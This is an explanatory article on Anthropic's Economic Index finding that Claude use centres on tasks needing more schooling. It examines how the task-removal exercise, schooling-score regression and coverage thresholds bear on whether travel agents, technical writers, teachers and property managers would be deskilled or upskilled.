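# Whether Claude takes the hardest or the most routine work in different occupations

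## The finding and the terms needed to read it

People tend to use the AI model Claude for tasks that require more education than most work does. *Economic primitives*, a January 2026 report by Claude's developer, Anthropic (2026), estimated that the tasks in a sample of conversations from November 2025 require an average of 14.4 years of schooling, about the level of a two-year associate's degree in the United States. The average for all tasks in the US economy was 13.2 years. If the tasks in the sample disappeared from people's jobs, the remaining work would require less education than before in most of the affected occupations and more in a few. For example, travel agents would lose the planning of complex trips but still issue tickets and collect payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping but still negotiate contracts.

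The gap of 1.2 years does not by itself show that Claude takes the harder part of anyone's job. Office workers use Claude far more than roofers do, and office work generally takes more schooling, so a gap like this could appear even if people brought Claude only the simplest tasks in every office. The evidence on individual jobs comes from the task-removal exercise, in which Anthropic deleted the tasks in its sample from each occupation's task list and compared the average schooling requirement before and after. In a shorter summary of the report, Anthropic (2026) called this an experiment, wrote that it was "not necessarily predicting" the outcome, and noted that the labour market could adjust in ways the calculation ignores.

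### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index is a continuing series of reports and datasets on what people do with Claude. On its public site, Anthropic breaks the results down by US state and by hundreds of occupations. *Economic primitives*, the fourth report, drew on two random samples from 13 to 20 November 2025. One contains a million conversations on Claude.ai, the chat product that individuals use through free or paid accounts. The other contains a million records from the API, the programming interface used mostly by businesses to build Claude into their own systems. An API record is a single prompt with its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange.

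Work accounted for 74% of the records in the API sample but only 46% of the conversations in the Claude.ai sample. Another 35% of the Claude.ai conversations were personal, and 19% were for coursework. The headline comparison of 14.4 with 13.2 years uses the Claude.ai sample, so it comes from a product where less than half of the use is for work.

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the anonymised transcripts. Claude answered the same questions about each one: how complex the task was, what skills it drew on, what it was for, how much Claude decided on its own, and whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations and considers Claude's answers right in direction but not exact.

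The conversations were sampled just before the release of the more powerful Claude Opus 4.5, and most ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), published in March, used new samples from February 2026 and found few tasks on Claude.ai that had not appeared in earlier samples. The share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks stayed at about 49%. But how people used Claude was changing quickly. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) described sessions that increasingly consist of long stretches of work by Claude through two newer products, Claude Code and Cowork, and conceded that chat transcripts no longer give a full picture.

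Anthropic connects conversations with jobs using O*NET, a US government database that describes each occupation through short statements of the tasks its workers do. One task in O*NET OnLine's *Travel Agents* begins "Plan, describe, arrange, and sell itinerary tour packages". If a user asks Claude to plan a ten-day trip to Portugal, the system may match the conversation to that task. A task counts as covered if at least 15 conversations in the sample match it.

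### Why it matters which tasks go

Many economists treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that the same worker performs. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also consults with patients, manages staff and keeps up with research. A plumber estimates costs and orders supplies as well as fixing pipes. Some tasks in each bundle take years of training, but almost anyone could do some of the others.

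A job's tasks stay bundled because splitting them between workers would often be inefficient. Autor and Thompson (2025) point out in *Expertise* that most professionals file their own travel receipts, although the work takes no special skill, because only the traveller knows why each expense arose. So when a machine takes over part of a job, the same worker keeps the rest, which may be harder or easier than the job was before.

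Accounting clerks and inventory clerks show how much it can matter whether automation takes an occupation's hardest or most routine work. Both occupations involved a lot of rule-bound record-keeping in 1980, and computers took over much of it. Accounting software removed filing and basic arithmetic and left accounting clerks with complicated reconciliations. Scanners and stock-management systems removed the tracking and price calculations that had been the most skilled part of an inventory clerk's work, and left counting and stocking. Between 1980 and 2018, on Autor and Thompson's figures, the average real hourly wage of accounting clerks rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. The wage of inventory clerks fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

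Counting the tasks computers had taken would have put the two occupations in the same group. In lecture slides from MIT (2026), Autor makes the same point with an imaginary occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. Productivity rises whichever tasks are lost. Losing the expert tasks also raises employment, while wages hold steady or fall, but losing the inexpert tasks raises wages, while employment holds steady or falls.

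Whether a task belongs to the harder part of a job also depends on the job. In an example from Autor and Thompson, proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a skilled task for an editorial assistant. The covered tasks that Anthropic cites for travel agents and property managers all fall between 12.6 and 13.5 years of schooling. Work at roughly that level is near the top of the range for a travel agent's tasks and near the bottom for a property manager's, so removing it lowers the average for travel agents and raises it for property managers.

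The task-removal exercise of January 2026 treats a job as a bundle of tasks and either deletes each task or leaves it alone. It doesn't account for tasks that a worker still does but now finishes in half the time, or for new duties such as checking Claude's output. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030, allows for both. It divides a nurse's tasks into those that AI leaves unchanged, augments, automates or newly creates.

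### What "hardest" and "covered" mean

In Anthropic's result, the hardest tasks are those with the highest schooling score, an estimate of a task's education level. O*NET gives no education level for individual tasks, so Anthropic trained a statistical model to estimate one from each task's wording. A task scores high when it resembles the tasks of occupations whose workers have spent many years in education. The score does not capture what people learn on the job or how hard the task is for Claude.

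For electricians, connecting wires to circuit breakers and transformers gets a low schooling score, yet few people can do it safely without training. Autor and Thompson would count it as a task that demands expertise. They use the term for a capability that not every worker has, which earns a wage premium and keeps others out of the occupation. They find that expertise predicts pay even among occupations with similar levels of education. Ranking an electrician's tasks by schooling could therefore give a different order of difficulty than ranking them by expertise.

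"Routine" is also ambiguous. Economists usually use it for tasks that follow explicit rules, and such a task can be the most skilled part of a job, as calculating prices once was for inventory clerks. Anthropic ranks tasks only by the schooling they require, so in its results the more routine tasks in an occupation are those that require less schooling, whether or not they follow rules.

The Index contains another figure in years of schooling that is easy to confuse with the schooling score. It is Claude's estimate of the education a person would need to understand the user's prompt. Anthropic reported that this figure fell from 12.2 years in November 2025 to 11.9 in February 2026. The decline concerns the wording of prompts and does not show that the covered tasks had come to require less schooling.

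A covered task is one that people have brought to Claude often enough to count. Those people may still do the task themselves at work, and they may not belong to the occupation at all. The request to plan ten days in Portugal could come from a travel agent with a client or from a family planning its own holiday, and Anthropic lists travel itineraries among the most common plans that people make with Claude for personal use. The family's conversation might still matter to travel agents, because they could lose a customer. But that would reduce demand for the whole occupation rather than remove one task and leave the others in place.

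Anthropic acknowledges that coverage alone is weak evidence of what happens in workplaces. It thinks Claude probably replaces manual work for data entry clerks, but when a conversation matches the task of giving a lecture, it is unclear whether any teacher spends less time lecturing.

The Index records how users divide the work with Claude within a conversation. Anthropic calls this automation when the user hands over a task with little or no further input, for example by asking for a translation, or for an edited email and then a more casual version. It calls this augmentation when the user works on the task with Claude, asks for an explanation, or seeks feedback on their own work. On Claude.ai in November 2025, 52% of conversations were augmentation, 45% were automation, and the rest fitted neither class. In the API sample, about three-quarters were automation. A task can count as covered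 through either kind of use.

Automation in Anthropic's sense describes a conversation with Claude. Autor and Thompson use the word for the transfer of a task from workers to machines, after which the economy no longer needs anyone with the skill to do it. A user who pastes a letter into Claude and asks for a French translation has automated a task by Anthropic's definition, though translators' jobs may not have changed. The task-removal exercise, however, treats every covered task as if it had already been automated in Autor and Thompson's sense, including tasks that people mostly work through with Claude's help.

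### Deskilled jobs and lost skills

Anthropic uses "deskilling" to mean that the tasks remaining in a job require less skill than the old mix did. Upskilling is the reverse. Many people use "deskilling" to mean that a person loses an ability, or never acquires it, because a tool does the work. "Skill loss" is a clearer name for that.

A job can be deskilled without the worker losing any skill, and the reverse can also happen. If a travel agent's employer moves all itinerary planning to Claude, her job is deskilled immediately, although she can still plan a trip as well as ever. A colleague whose duties have not changed, but who lets Claude draft every itinerary, may struggle after two years to write one unaided. The January result concerns only the first agent's situation, and it is only a calculation of what would remain of a job if the tasks were removed.

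Wages, employment figures, job advertisements and accounts of how employers reorganise work can show whether jobs are changing in this way. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's hiring managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation. Both studies cover employers that already use Claude, and Anthropic is an extreme case among them. The studies provide evidence about what jobs contain and whom employers want, but not about whether the people in those jobs are getting better or worse at their work.

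Evidence on skill loss has to come from the workers themselves. For a survey published in June 2026, Anthropic linked responses to usage data for about 9,700 Claude users. In the survey, 68% said they were learning more with AI, and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. People who delegated more to Claude reported learning at about the same rate as everyone else. These are self-assessments from people who choose to use Claude regularly, and Anthropic acknowledges that people's skills can erode even while they report learning more. Experiments and clinical studies that test people without the tool, after they have had time to rely on it, measure skill loss more directly.

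## How Anthropic measured which tasks Claude covers

For the task-removal exercise, Anthropic needed to know whether people bring each task in an occupation to Claude and how much schooling the task requires. It counted conversations to determine the first and had to estimate the second with a statistical model. It then compared two averages.

### From conversations to covered tasks

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 match a million Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 to O*NET tasks. For instance, a request to find out why a program keeps crashing could be matched to modifying software to correct errors, the most common task in the sample. Some conversations match no task and are labeled "none" in the public dataset, according to its guide, Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026).

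*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a paper on how measurement choices affect estimates of AI's reach, reports that a recent version of O*NET has 923 occupations and nearly 18,800 occupation-task pairs, or about 20 tasks per occupation. Anthropic found just over 3,000 different tasks on Claude.ai.

The minimum of 15 conversations for a covered task is meant to protect privacy, and the same filter requires at least five different user accounts. It does not mark the point at which Claude starts to matter for a job. Elsewhere in the January report, Anthropic used higher minimums of 100 conversations to compare the characteristics of tasks and 200 to estimate productivity gains.

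Because the minimum is so low, rare use counts as much as heavy use. Correcting software errors made up 6% of the conversations, or about 60,000, but it counts the same as a task with 15 conversations.

Coverage also depends on the size of the sample. A task that appears 15 times in a million conversations would appear only once or twice in 100,000, too few to count. Anthropic's productivity estimate depended heavily on the minimum number of conversations. With a minimum of 200, Anthropic calculated that Claude-like AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. With a minimum of 15, the figure rose to about 5 points, an increase that Anthropic called mechanical. The task-removal exercise uses the lower minimum. A higher one could move its result in either direction, depending on whether the rarer tasks require more or less schooling than the common ones.

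Estimates of coverage vary with the data used. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the 2025 paper that began Anthropic's series, estimated that about 4% of occupations had AI use in at least three-quarters of their tasks. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) matched openly available chat data to O*NET and estimated 0.4%. It also found relatively less use for educational tasks and more for protective services, such as policing and firefighting. The two projects differ in their users and matching methods, so the cause of the tenfold gap is unclear. But a list of covered tasks with less teaching and more policing would probably have a lower average schooling score.

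A student revising for an exam with Claude can also cause a tutor's task to be counted as covered. Education and library occupations accounted for 15% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, and Anthropic attributes most of this to help with coursework and review and to the preparation of teaching materials. The public dataset divides the conversations for each task into work, coursework and personal use, so a stricter version of the exercise could leave out tasks that people mostly bring to Claude outside work. A later Anthropic measure partly addresses this problem. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?*, it combines API traffic with only the work-related conversations on Claude.ai.

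Anthropic's chart of covered tasks uses only Claude.ai data. This is an awkward choice for a hypothetical in which tasks are removed from workers' jobs, because businesses delegate far more through the API. Anthropic wrote in its March report that when a task moves from Claude.ai to the API, it may be a sign that the work is about to change.

### Estimating how much schooling a task requires

Anthropic produced the schooling scores by looking for a relationship between the wording of tasks and the education levels that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for whole occupations.

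Anthropic began by turning each task statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The model it used, all-mpnet-base-v2, is freely available and produces 768 numbers for any sentence. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the embeddings of "Collect payment from customers" and "take people's money for tickets" would be fairly close even though the two have no words in common. The 768 numbers represent the meaning together, and no single one stands for a property such as "legal" or "manual".

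Anthropic then used ridge regression to predict years of schooling from these numbers. An ordinary linear regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and looks for the weights that bring the totals closest to the known figures. With 768 weights to adjust, it can end up fitting accidents of phrasing that mean nothing in other sentences. Ridge regression limits this by penalising large weights. If xᵢ is the embedding of task i and yᵢ is the education level of its occupation, the method finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

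Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first sum measures how far the predictions miss, the second measures the size of the weights, and λ sets how much the second counts. A task's schooling score is the prediction, b + w·xᵢ.

In Anthropic's example, legal secretaries have 12 years of schooling, which corresponds to finishing high school, and all their tasks enter the regression with that figure. But the task of searching publications and databases for laws and court decisions relevant to a case gets a schooling score of 17.7 years. The score is higher because the task's wording resembles that of lawyers' and paralegals' tasks, and the regression applies the same weights to every occupation.

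The method works only because the regression fits its training data imperfectly. If it predicted every occupation's education level perfectly, all of a legal secretary's tasks would score exactly 12, and there would be no harder or easier ones to remove. All the variation within an occupation is what a statistician would normally call prediction error. Some of it reflects real differences between tasks, and some is noise or comes from how the tasks happen to be worded. The two can't be separated using the official data, which don't give education levels for individual tasks.

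The score of 17.7 years is better evidence that legal research is among a secretary's more demanding tasks than that it takes 17.7 years of education. That is well over the 16 years needed for a bachelor's degree, yet people in a 12-year occupation do the work. They may have learned it on the job, or a lawyer's search may call for more judgement than a secretary's, even though O*NET describes the two in similar words.

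Anthropic compared one of its education measures with outside data and found that the schooling needed to understand users' prompts was higher for occupations in which more workers have a bachelor's degree. But this check tests only the measure based on prompts, not the schooling scores or the ranking of tasks within an occupation.

Anthropic acknowledges that even an accurate measure of schooling would misjudge some skilled tasks, such as an electrician's wiring. The regression uses only formal education, so an electrician's years as an apprentice add nothing to the score.

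This could reverse the result for an occupation. Suppose electricians used Claude for written estimates and reports, and these scored higher than wiring because they resemble office work. Removing the paperwork would make the job look deskilled, but by Autor and Thompson's standard, the electrician would have lost routine work and kept the expert part. Anthropic therefore limits its discussion of wages to the case where its education levels can stand in for expertise. They probably do this better in office jobs, where Claude is used most, than in trades that people learn by doing.

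### Removing the tasks and comparing the averages

Anthropic's two economy-wide averages, 13.2 years for all tasks and 14.4 for covered tasks, come from distributions weighted by employment, so a task from an occupation with a million workers counts ten times as much as one from an occupation with 100,000. Once a task has passed the minimum number of conversations, additional conversations don't affect its weight. The average across conversations could therefore be quite different from the 14.4 years for covered tasks.

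The gap of 1.2 years is not the amount by which work would be deskilled. Removing tasks changes an average by an amount that also depends on how many tasks go. If covered tasks make up a share c of a job and have an average score C, and the remaining tasks have an average score U, the job starts with an average of cC + (1 − c)U and ends with U. The change is therefore

c × (U − C)

Removing the covered tasks lowers the average if they score higher than the rest, and raises it if they score lower. For the economy as a whole, if covered tasks made up a quarter of the weighted total, the rest would have to average 12.8 years. Removing the covered tasks would then lower the overall average by 0.4 years, a third of the gap between the covered tasks' average and the overall average.

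Anthropic lists technical writers, who produce manuals and similar documents, among the deskilled occupations and gives the scores for four of their tasks.

| Technical writer's task | Schooling score | In the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse developments in a field to see whether revisions are needed | 18.7 years | Removed |
| Review published materials and recommend changes | 16.4 years | Removed |
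| Draw sketches to illustrate materials | 13.6 years | Kept |
| Observe production, development and experiments | 13.5 years | Kept |

The four scores have an unweighted mean of 15.55 years, which falls by two years to 13.55 without the first two tasks. This calculation illustrates the method and is not Anthropic's figure for technical writers, who also have other tasks. Anthropic quotes these four as examples of what would go and what would stay, so they may show a sharper contrast than the full list.

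The calculation above also treats the four tasks as equal parts of the job. If a writer instead spends 10% of her time on each of the first two tasks and 40% on each of the others, her average starts at 14.35 years and falls by only 0.8. Anthropic doesn't mention weighting tasks within an occupation when it describes the removal step, although elsewhere in the report it estimates how long tasks take and how often workers do them. It uses those estimates to calculate effective AI coverage, the share of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully. The estimates make a considerable difference for microbiologists, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory research that takes up most of their time.

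Researchers could also weight tasks by how important workers consider them. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of the instructions people publish on GitHub for AI agents, found usable importance ratings for more than 95% of O*NET's task statements. Anthropic's later measure of Claude use by occupation, called penetration, does weight tasks by time, as *Who Counts as Exposed?* explains. It measures how much of an occupation's work people do with Claude, but it doesn't distinguish harder tasks from easier ones.

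### All of a task or none of it

The exercise removes each covered task completely. If the technical writer had spent equal time on all four tasks and Claude took over only half of her time on each of the first two, her average would fall from 15.55 to about 14.9 years instead of 13.55.

Even that assumes that Claude takes a representative half. Anthropic notes that a single O*NET debugging task can mean fixing a small error in one function or restructuring an entire codebase. If programmers give Claude the small errors and keep the restructuring, their remaining debugging becomes harder on average. The exercise would still count the whole task as lost, and would count that loss as a step towards deskilling if debugging has a high schooling score. The score applies to the O*NET statement as a whole, so it doesn't reflect whether people bring Claude the easy or the hard cases.

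A conversation may also cover only the part of a task that can be done in a chat window. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?*, a task can look suitable for AI but still depend on physical access, real-time interaction or exact execution. A technical writer might ask Claude to summarise recent developments in battery design, and the conversation could match the first task in the table, even though the writer might still need to talk to the company's engineers to decide which manuals need revision.

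The exercise also doesn't measure whether Claude did the task well. Anthropic cautions in the chapter's conclusion that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks it gets, which could make professionals more valuable as judges of its work instead of displacing them.

### What happens after the tasks are gone

The exercise treats the tasks that remain after deletion as the new job, but an employer would normally give the worker something else to do with the freed time. The technical writer might spend it checking Claude's recommendations, which could require as much knowledge as making them did.

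She might also do more of the covered work. If reviewing a manual becomes much cheaper, her company may want every manual reviewed each month instead of once a year. Anthropic acknowledges in its conclusion that the impact depends on whether higher productivity in a task increases demand for it, and on how the tasks in a job complement one another.

Anthropic responds to such objections by limiting its claim. It declines to predict deskilling, and in its summary of the report it describes deskilling as a "first-order effect", the immediate result of removing the tasks before anything else changes. The full report adds that new models and new uses will change which tasks are covered, and could turn the net effect from deskilling into upskilling.

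This is a fair answer to the complaint that the exercise leaves out new tasks and rising demand. If the result only describes where the covered tasks rank within each occupation, it does not require a forecast of how employers will respond. But the answer does not address the electrician's wiring, the missing time weights or the low minimum for coverage, which affect the ranking itself and could change which occupations appear to lose their harder tasks.

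The result may also not describe an individual worker's job well. O*NET pools the work of everyone in an occupation, but not everyone does every task, as Anthropic noted in its June report. Anthropic gave this as one reason the people it surveyed thought AI could do more of their work than the usage data for their occupations suggested. A technical writer who never visits a factory or draws a sketch would have much less work left after the deletion than the exercise assumes.

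### The published data and later studies

Outsiders can check only part of the calculation. Anthropic's documentation for the January dataset lists how often each O*NET task appears, how often Claude succeeds at it, and how long it would take a person, among other measures. It does not list the schooling scores or each occupation's average before and after the removal. Anthropic has also released data on job exposure and task penetration, according to its overview of the releases, but these are different measures. The public evidence on particular occupations is therefore mainly the examples in the report.

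One column in the January data holds the separate estimate for users' prompts, but the documentation describes it as the estimated years of human education "required for the task". Anyone trying to fill the gap could mistake it for the schooling score.

A researcher could rebuild the schooling scores, because the task statements, the official education levels and the embedding model are all public. Anthropic's note on the method specifies the model and the type of regression but not the value of λ, the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty pulls all the predictions closer to the overall average, so the rebuilt scores might rank the same tasks highest but have different gaps between them.

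Anthropic did not repeat the exercise in the main text of either of its next two reports. In March 2026, it restated that tasks on Claude tend to require more education, then measured their value in wages. The average task on Claude.ai was in work that paid $47.90 an hour in February, down from $49.30 in its earlier data. This measure gives each task the average wage of the workers who perform it, so it can show whether Claude is used for well-paid occupations, but not which of a worker's tasks are the hardest.

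The February data suggest that a repeat would have found nearly the same averages, because so few new tasks were added to the cumulative list of covered tasks. The way people used Claude.ai changed more, with coursework falling from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rising from 35% to 42%. A measure based only on whether a task has ever passed the minimum would miss most of that shift.

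Neither Anthropic nor anyone else appears to have published a repeat of the full exercise, so its results still rest on how people used Claude in November 2025. The June report looked at the outputs people get from Claude and their expectations for their jobs. In mid-November 2026, the Index's public page still listed 26 June as the date of its last update. Outside researchers have used similar data for other purposes, such as measuring how many of an occupation's tasks people do with AI or which tasks they delegate to agents.

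## Which occupations lose their harder tasks and which lose their routine ones

In its January report, Anthropic names travel agents, technical writers and several teaching professions among the occupations that would be deskilled in the task-removal exercise. The only occupation it names as upskilled is real estate managers, also called property managers. Anthropic gives no count for either group, but its summary describes the upskilled occupations as "a rarer few".

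| Occupation | Examples of covered tasks | Examples of tasks left | Average schooling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | Planning and selling itineraries (13.5 years), calculating costs (13.4) | Issuing tickets (12.0), taking payment (11.5) | Falls |
| Technical writers | Analysing developments in a field (18.7), reviewing published materials (16.4) | Drawing sketches (13.6), observing production (13.5) | Falls |
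| Teachers in several occupations | Grading, advising students, writing grants, research (no published scores) | Lecturing in person, managing a classroom (no published scores) | Falls |
| Property managers | Keeping sales records (12.8), reviewing rents (12.6) | Securing loans, negotiating with architecture firms, meeting boards (no published scores) | Rises |

### Travel agents

O*NET OnLine lists eight tasks for travel agents, and Anthropic gives schooling scores for four of them. Those four average 12.6 years. Without itinerary planning and cost calculation, the average falls to 11.75, a drop of just under a year. The same calculation for technical writers gives a drop of two years. The drop is smaller for travel agents because their tasks have more similar scores, with planning a tour only two years higher than taking a payment.

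The other four tasks are talking with customers about what they want, booking transport and hotels, keeping client records, and giving out travel information. The travel agents page on Singulariki, an independent website that rearranges Anthropic's public data by occupation, also shows Claude conversations that match at least two of these tasks, talking with customers and giving out travel information.

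The exercise would therefore delete the conversation in which a travel agent finds out where a client wants to go, when, and for how much, but leave the agent the task of taking payments. This odd result comes from the matching, because someone who asks Claude where to go in May on a small budget is having that conversation with Claude instead of an agent.

O*NET's list of eight tasks also leaves out resolving clients' travel problems, which its general description of the occupation includes as something agents may help with. Finding a new route for a family after an airline cancels their connection could be among the hardest things an agent does. Agents would still do this work after the deletion, but because it isn't on the list, it has no schooling score and can't raise the average of the remaining tasks.

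The tasks left to agents, ticketing and taking payment, require less education, but agents already consider them central to the job. O*NET asks workers to rate the importance of their tasks on a five-point scale. In the ratings that Singulariki reproduces, taking payment gets 4.6, the same as calculating costs and talking with the customer, and ticketing gets 4.3. Weighting the tasks by importance would therefore hardly change the result.

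### Teachers

The tasks that teachers would lose in the exercise include writing grants and conducting research, which primary school teachers rarely do, so Anthropic seems to have mainly university teachers in mind. Without published scores, readers can't tell how far the average falls or how low the model rated classroom work.

It is also unclear how much lecturing the exercise removes. Anthropic lists lecturing in person among the tasks that Claude leaves to teachers, but elsewhere in the same chapter it discusses Claude conversations that match the task of giving a lecture. Both could be true, because O*NET lists university teachers separately by subject, each with its own lecturing task, and lecturing might meet the minimum of 15 conversations in some subjects but not in others. For example, if many people ask Claude to explain the causes of the First World War, the exercise could remove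 lecturing from history teachers but not from teachers of subjects that people ask about less.

The claim that teachers are deskilled depends heavily on measuring difficulty by schooling. Research and grant writing probably score high because they resemble the work of scientists, who spend many years in education. Keeping thirty fourteen-year-olds working also takes training and practice, and many people with doctorates can't do it. By Autor and Thompson's standard of expertise, a school teacher who no longer graded but still taught her class might have lost the routine part of her job. The deskilling result is more convincing for university teachers, whose research is expert work on either measure.

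In a March paper on the labour market, Anthropic (2026) used teachers as an example of lower exposure, because AI can grade homework but not manage a classroom. Teachers are therefore less exposed than people who can do their whole job remotely. The January exercise starts from the same division of tasks and counts teachers among the deskilled. The two results are compatible because even if a job loses only a small share of its tasks, those can be the harder ones.

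### Property managers

Anthropic describes the work that property managers lose as routine administration, and the two covered tasks it cites, keeping sales records and reviewing rents against the market, fit that description. But property managers have many other tasks, and people use Claude for some of those too.

Singulariki's *Property, Real Estate, and Community Association Managers* lists 27 O*NET tasks for the occupation. At least seven appear in the January data, including overseeing the operation of properties, planning repairs, showing homes to prospective tenants, acting as a go-between for tenants and owners, and negotiating sales and leases. Several of these are hard to call routine. Anthropic presents negotiation as the work that remains, but some of it appears in the data too.

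The wording of O*NET's tasks may explain some of this. A single statement combines negotiating the sale, lease or development of a property with completing and reviewing the documents. If a manager does all the negotiating and only asks Claude to check a lease for missing clauses, that request could still be matched to the statement, and the exercise would then delete both the negotiation and the paperwork.

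This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because the average rises if the 20 or so remaining tasks score higher on average than the covered ones, even when some of the covered ones are demanding. But Anthropic hasn't published scores for securing loans, negotiating with architecture firms or meeting with boards, so outsiders can't tell whether the rise is large or barely above zero.

### Why the rest of the job decides the side

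Itinerary planning and observing production both score 13.5 years, but the first is the highest-scoring travel agent task that Anthropic cites, while the second is the lowest-scoring of the four it cites for technical writers. Removing work at that level lowers the average for travel agents and would raise it for technical writers. Similarly, keeping sales records, a property manager's task that scores 12.8 years, would rank well above ticketing and payment among a travel agent's tasks.

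Claude takes work at different levels of difficulty. The covered tasks in Anthropic's examples require from 12.6 to 18.7 years of education. In all of them, a person can do much of the work by reading, writing and calculating, which is also possible in a chat window.

The tasks left over tend to need system access, physical presence, or a person with authority or responsibility. Issuing a ticket takes access to an airline's system. Observing production takes a visit to the factory, and a lecturer needs to be in the room. A bank will want someone with authority to sign for a loan, and a board will want to question the manager who is spending its money.

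Whether an occupation loses its harder or its routine tasks in the exercise therefore depends largely on where such tasks fall in its range of difficulty. In a travel agency, they are mostly clerical steps at the end of a sale. In property management, many of them are negotiations and meetings, which people usually take on later in their careers.

This would also explain why so few occupations are upskilled. Much of the work that requires hands or physical presence is in occupations with less schooling, and Anthropic's model gives low scores to tasks that resemble this work. The average score is more likely to rise in jobs where the work that requires presence is also the more senior work, as it often is in management.

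Anthropic's survey of Claude users provides some indirect support. In its June report, Anthropic found that managers made up 23% of respondents but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, and it suggested that managers use Claude for other work. Many respondents also named judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks. Other managers might therefore follow the same pattern as property managers, though they could also be using Claude for demanding analysis, in which case the average could fall.

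Tasks are compared within each occupation, so small errors in the estimated scores matter most where those scores are close together. For technical writers, the lower-scoring covered task and the higher-scoring leftover task are 2.8 years apart. For travel agents, the gap is 1.4 years. An error of about a year could bring a travel agent's "hard" and "routine" tasks almost level, so the classification of travel agents is less secure than that of technical writers.

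### Travellers and students

The exercise treats Claude use as if it came from the people who do the job. But only 46% of the Claude.ai conversations in the November sample were for work, and the share for trip planning appears to be much lower. Singulariki's *Plan, describe, arrange, and sell itinerary tour packages and promotional travel incentives* puts it at 24%.

It also gives itinerary planning 0.008% of records, which would be about 80 conversations in a sample of a million. About 19 of those would be for work. If Anthropic had counted only work conversations, the task would have passed the minimum of 15 by about four.

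Cost calculation might not have passed. It is about a quarter as common as itinerary planning in Singulariki's figures, so roughly two-thirds of its conversations would have to be for work for it to pass. If only itinerary planning were removed, the average of the four scored tasks would fall from 12.6 to 12.3 years instead of 11.75, and travel agents would still be on the deskilled side, but only just.

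These figures may be unreliable. Singulariki's occupation pages show usage shares about a hundred times larger than its page for the task. The cause appears to be a scaling error, since the travel agent page also lists a share of "4441%". On that page, only 7.7% of all conversations matched to travel agents are for work. Itinerary planning alone would account for nearly all of that, so the site may have counted missing values for the other tasks as zero. The 24% figure for itinerary planning is more believable.

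Anthropic's June report suggests that most people who use Claude to plan trips are travellers planning their own. Of the conversations in which Claude produced a plan or strategy, 49% were personal and 44% were for work. Travel itineraries were among the most common personal plans, while work plans mostly concerned new businesses and content strategies.

Location is less informative about users' occupations. In September 2025, Anthropic found that travel planning was one of the most over-represented uses of Claude in Hawaii. Tourism workers could account for this, but Anthropic locates conversations by internet address, so tourists using Claude in Hawaii would count too.

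If travellers are planning their own trips, agents lose customers rather than tasks, and their remaining work could become more skilled instead of less. People with simple trips seem the most likely to manage without an agent, so those who still pay for one may have complicated trips, such as taking twelve relatives to three countries. There would be fewer agents, but each might spend more time on difficult planning. The task-removal exercise can't show this, because it removes planning from every agent's job and keeps the number of customers the same.

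The figures for teachers have a similar problem, since much of the education-related use is students' coursework. The share of Claude.ai conversations that matched education and library work rose from 9% in January 2025 to 15% in November. Businesses use Claude for this much less. In another comparison in the January report, teaching tasks made up 16% of use on Claude.ai and 4% in the API sample.

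Even when output looks like a teacher's work, a student may have requested it. In June, Anthropic listed educational materials among the outputs characteristic of coursework, along with academic papers and maths. A student revising for a biology exam might ask Claude to write a practice quiz, which resembles preparing a test, and then to mark the answers, which resembles grading.

But students who use Claude for feedback take less work away from teachers than families who use it for trip planning take from travel agents. A family with a finished itinerary may never contact an agent, while a student who gets Claude's comments on a draft still hands in the essay for a teacher to grade. Grading therefore looks covered in these conversations, even though teachers still do all of it.

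The evidence for property managers is more closely tied to work. Singulariki classes 60.3% of their matched conversations as work, and if it counted missing values as zero, the true share is higher. Some of these users may be estate agents or landlords with a single flat, but most are dealing with property as a job or a business. Limiting the exercise to work conversations would probably weaken the results for travel agents and teachers more than the result for property managers.

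### Therapists, IT specialists and others in Fortune's list

Goldman (2026) interviewed Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist and a lead author of the January report, for the Fortune article *Worried about AI taking your job?* Goldman wrote that AI might raise the skills of radiologists and therapists. It could take over some of their most time-intensive tasks and give them more time with patients and clients. Data entry workers, IT specialists and travel agents might instead find their jobs simpler, without gaining time for any obvious higher-level task.

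The text of Anthropic's report gives the effect of removing the tasks Claude handles for only one of these five occupations, travel agents. Radiologists and data entry workers appear there under effective AI coverage, which measures how much of their day Claude could handle, not whether the remaining work would be harder. Goldman doesn't link the list to a particular calculation.

In Fortune, Goldman considers what people might do with the time they save, while the exercise compares the schooling scores of the tasks that remain. The two approaches could give opposite results for a radiologist. Reading scans takes years of training, so removing that task might well lower the average score, even if the radiologist then spent the time on valuable conversations with patients.

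The same question arises for therapists as for travel agents. Anthropic reports that users whose Claude.ai conversations match social service and healthcare occupations are seeking advice, counselling or information on personal matters. In June, it classed as personal more than 80% of the conversations in which Claude gave guidance. Many of these users are in the client's position. A therapist who has Claude write up her notes may gain time for her clients, as Goldman suggests, but people who talk to Claude about a divorce instead of seeing a therapist don't save her any time and may leave her with fewer clients.

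"IT specialist" is too broad a title to classify, since it could mean someone who resets passwords or designs a company's network. Computer and mathematical tasks made up about a third of Claude.ai conversations, so many of these workers' tasks are probably covered, but whether they lose their harder tasks or their routine ones depends on which tasks are left.

### AI agents and the remaining tasks

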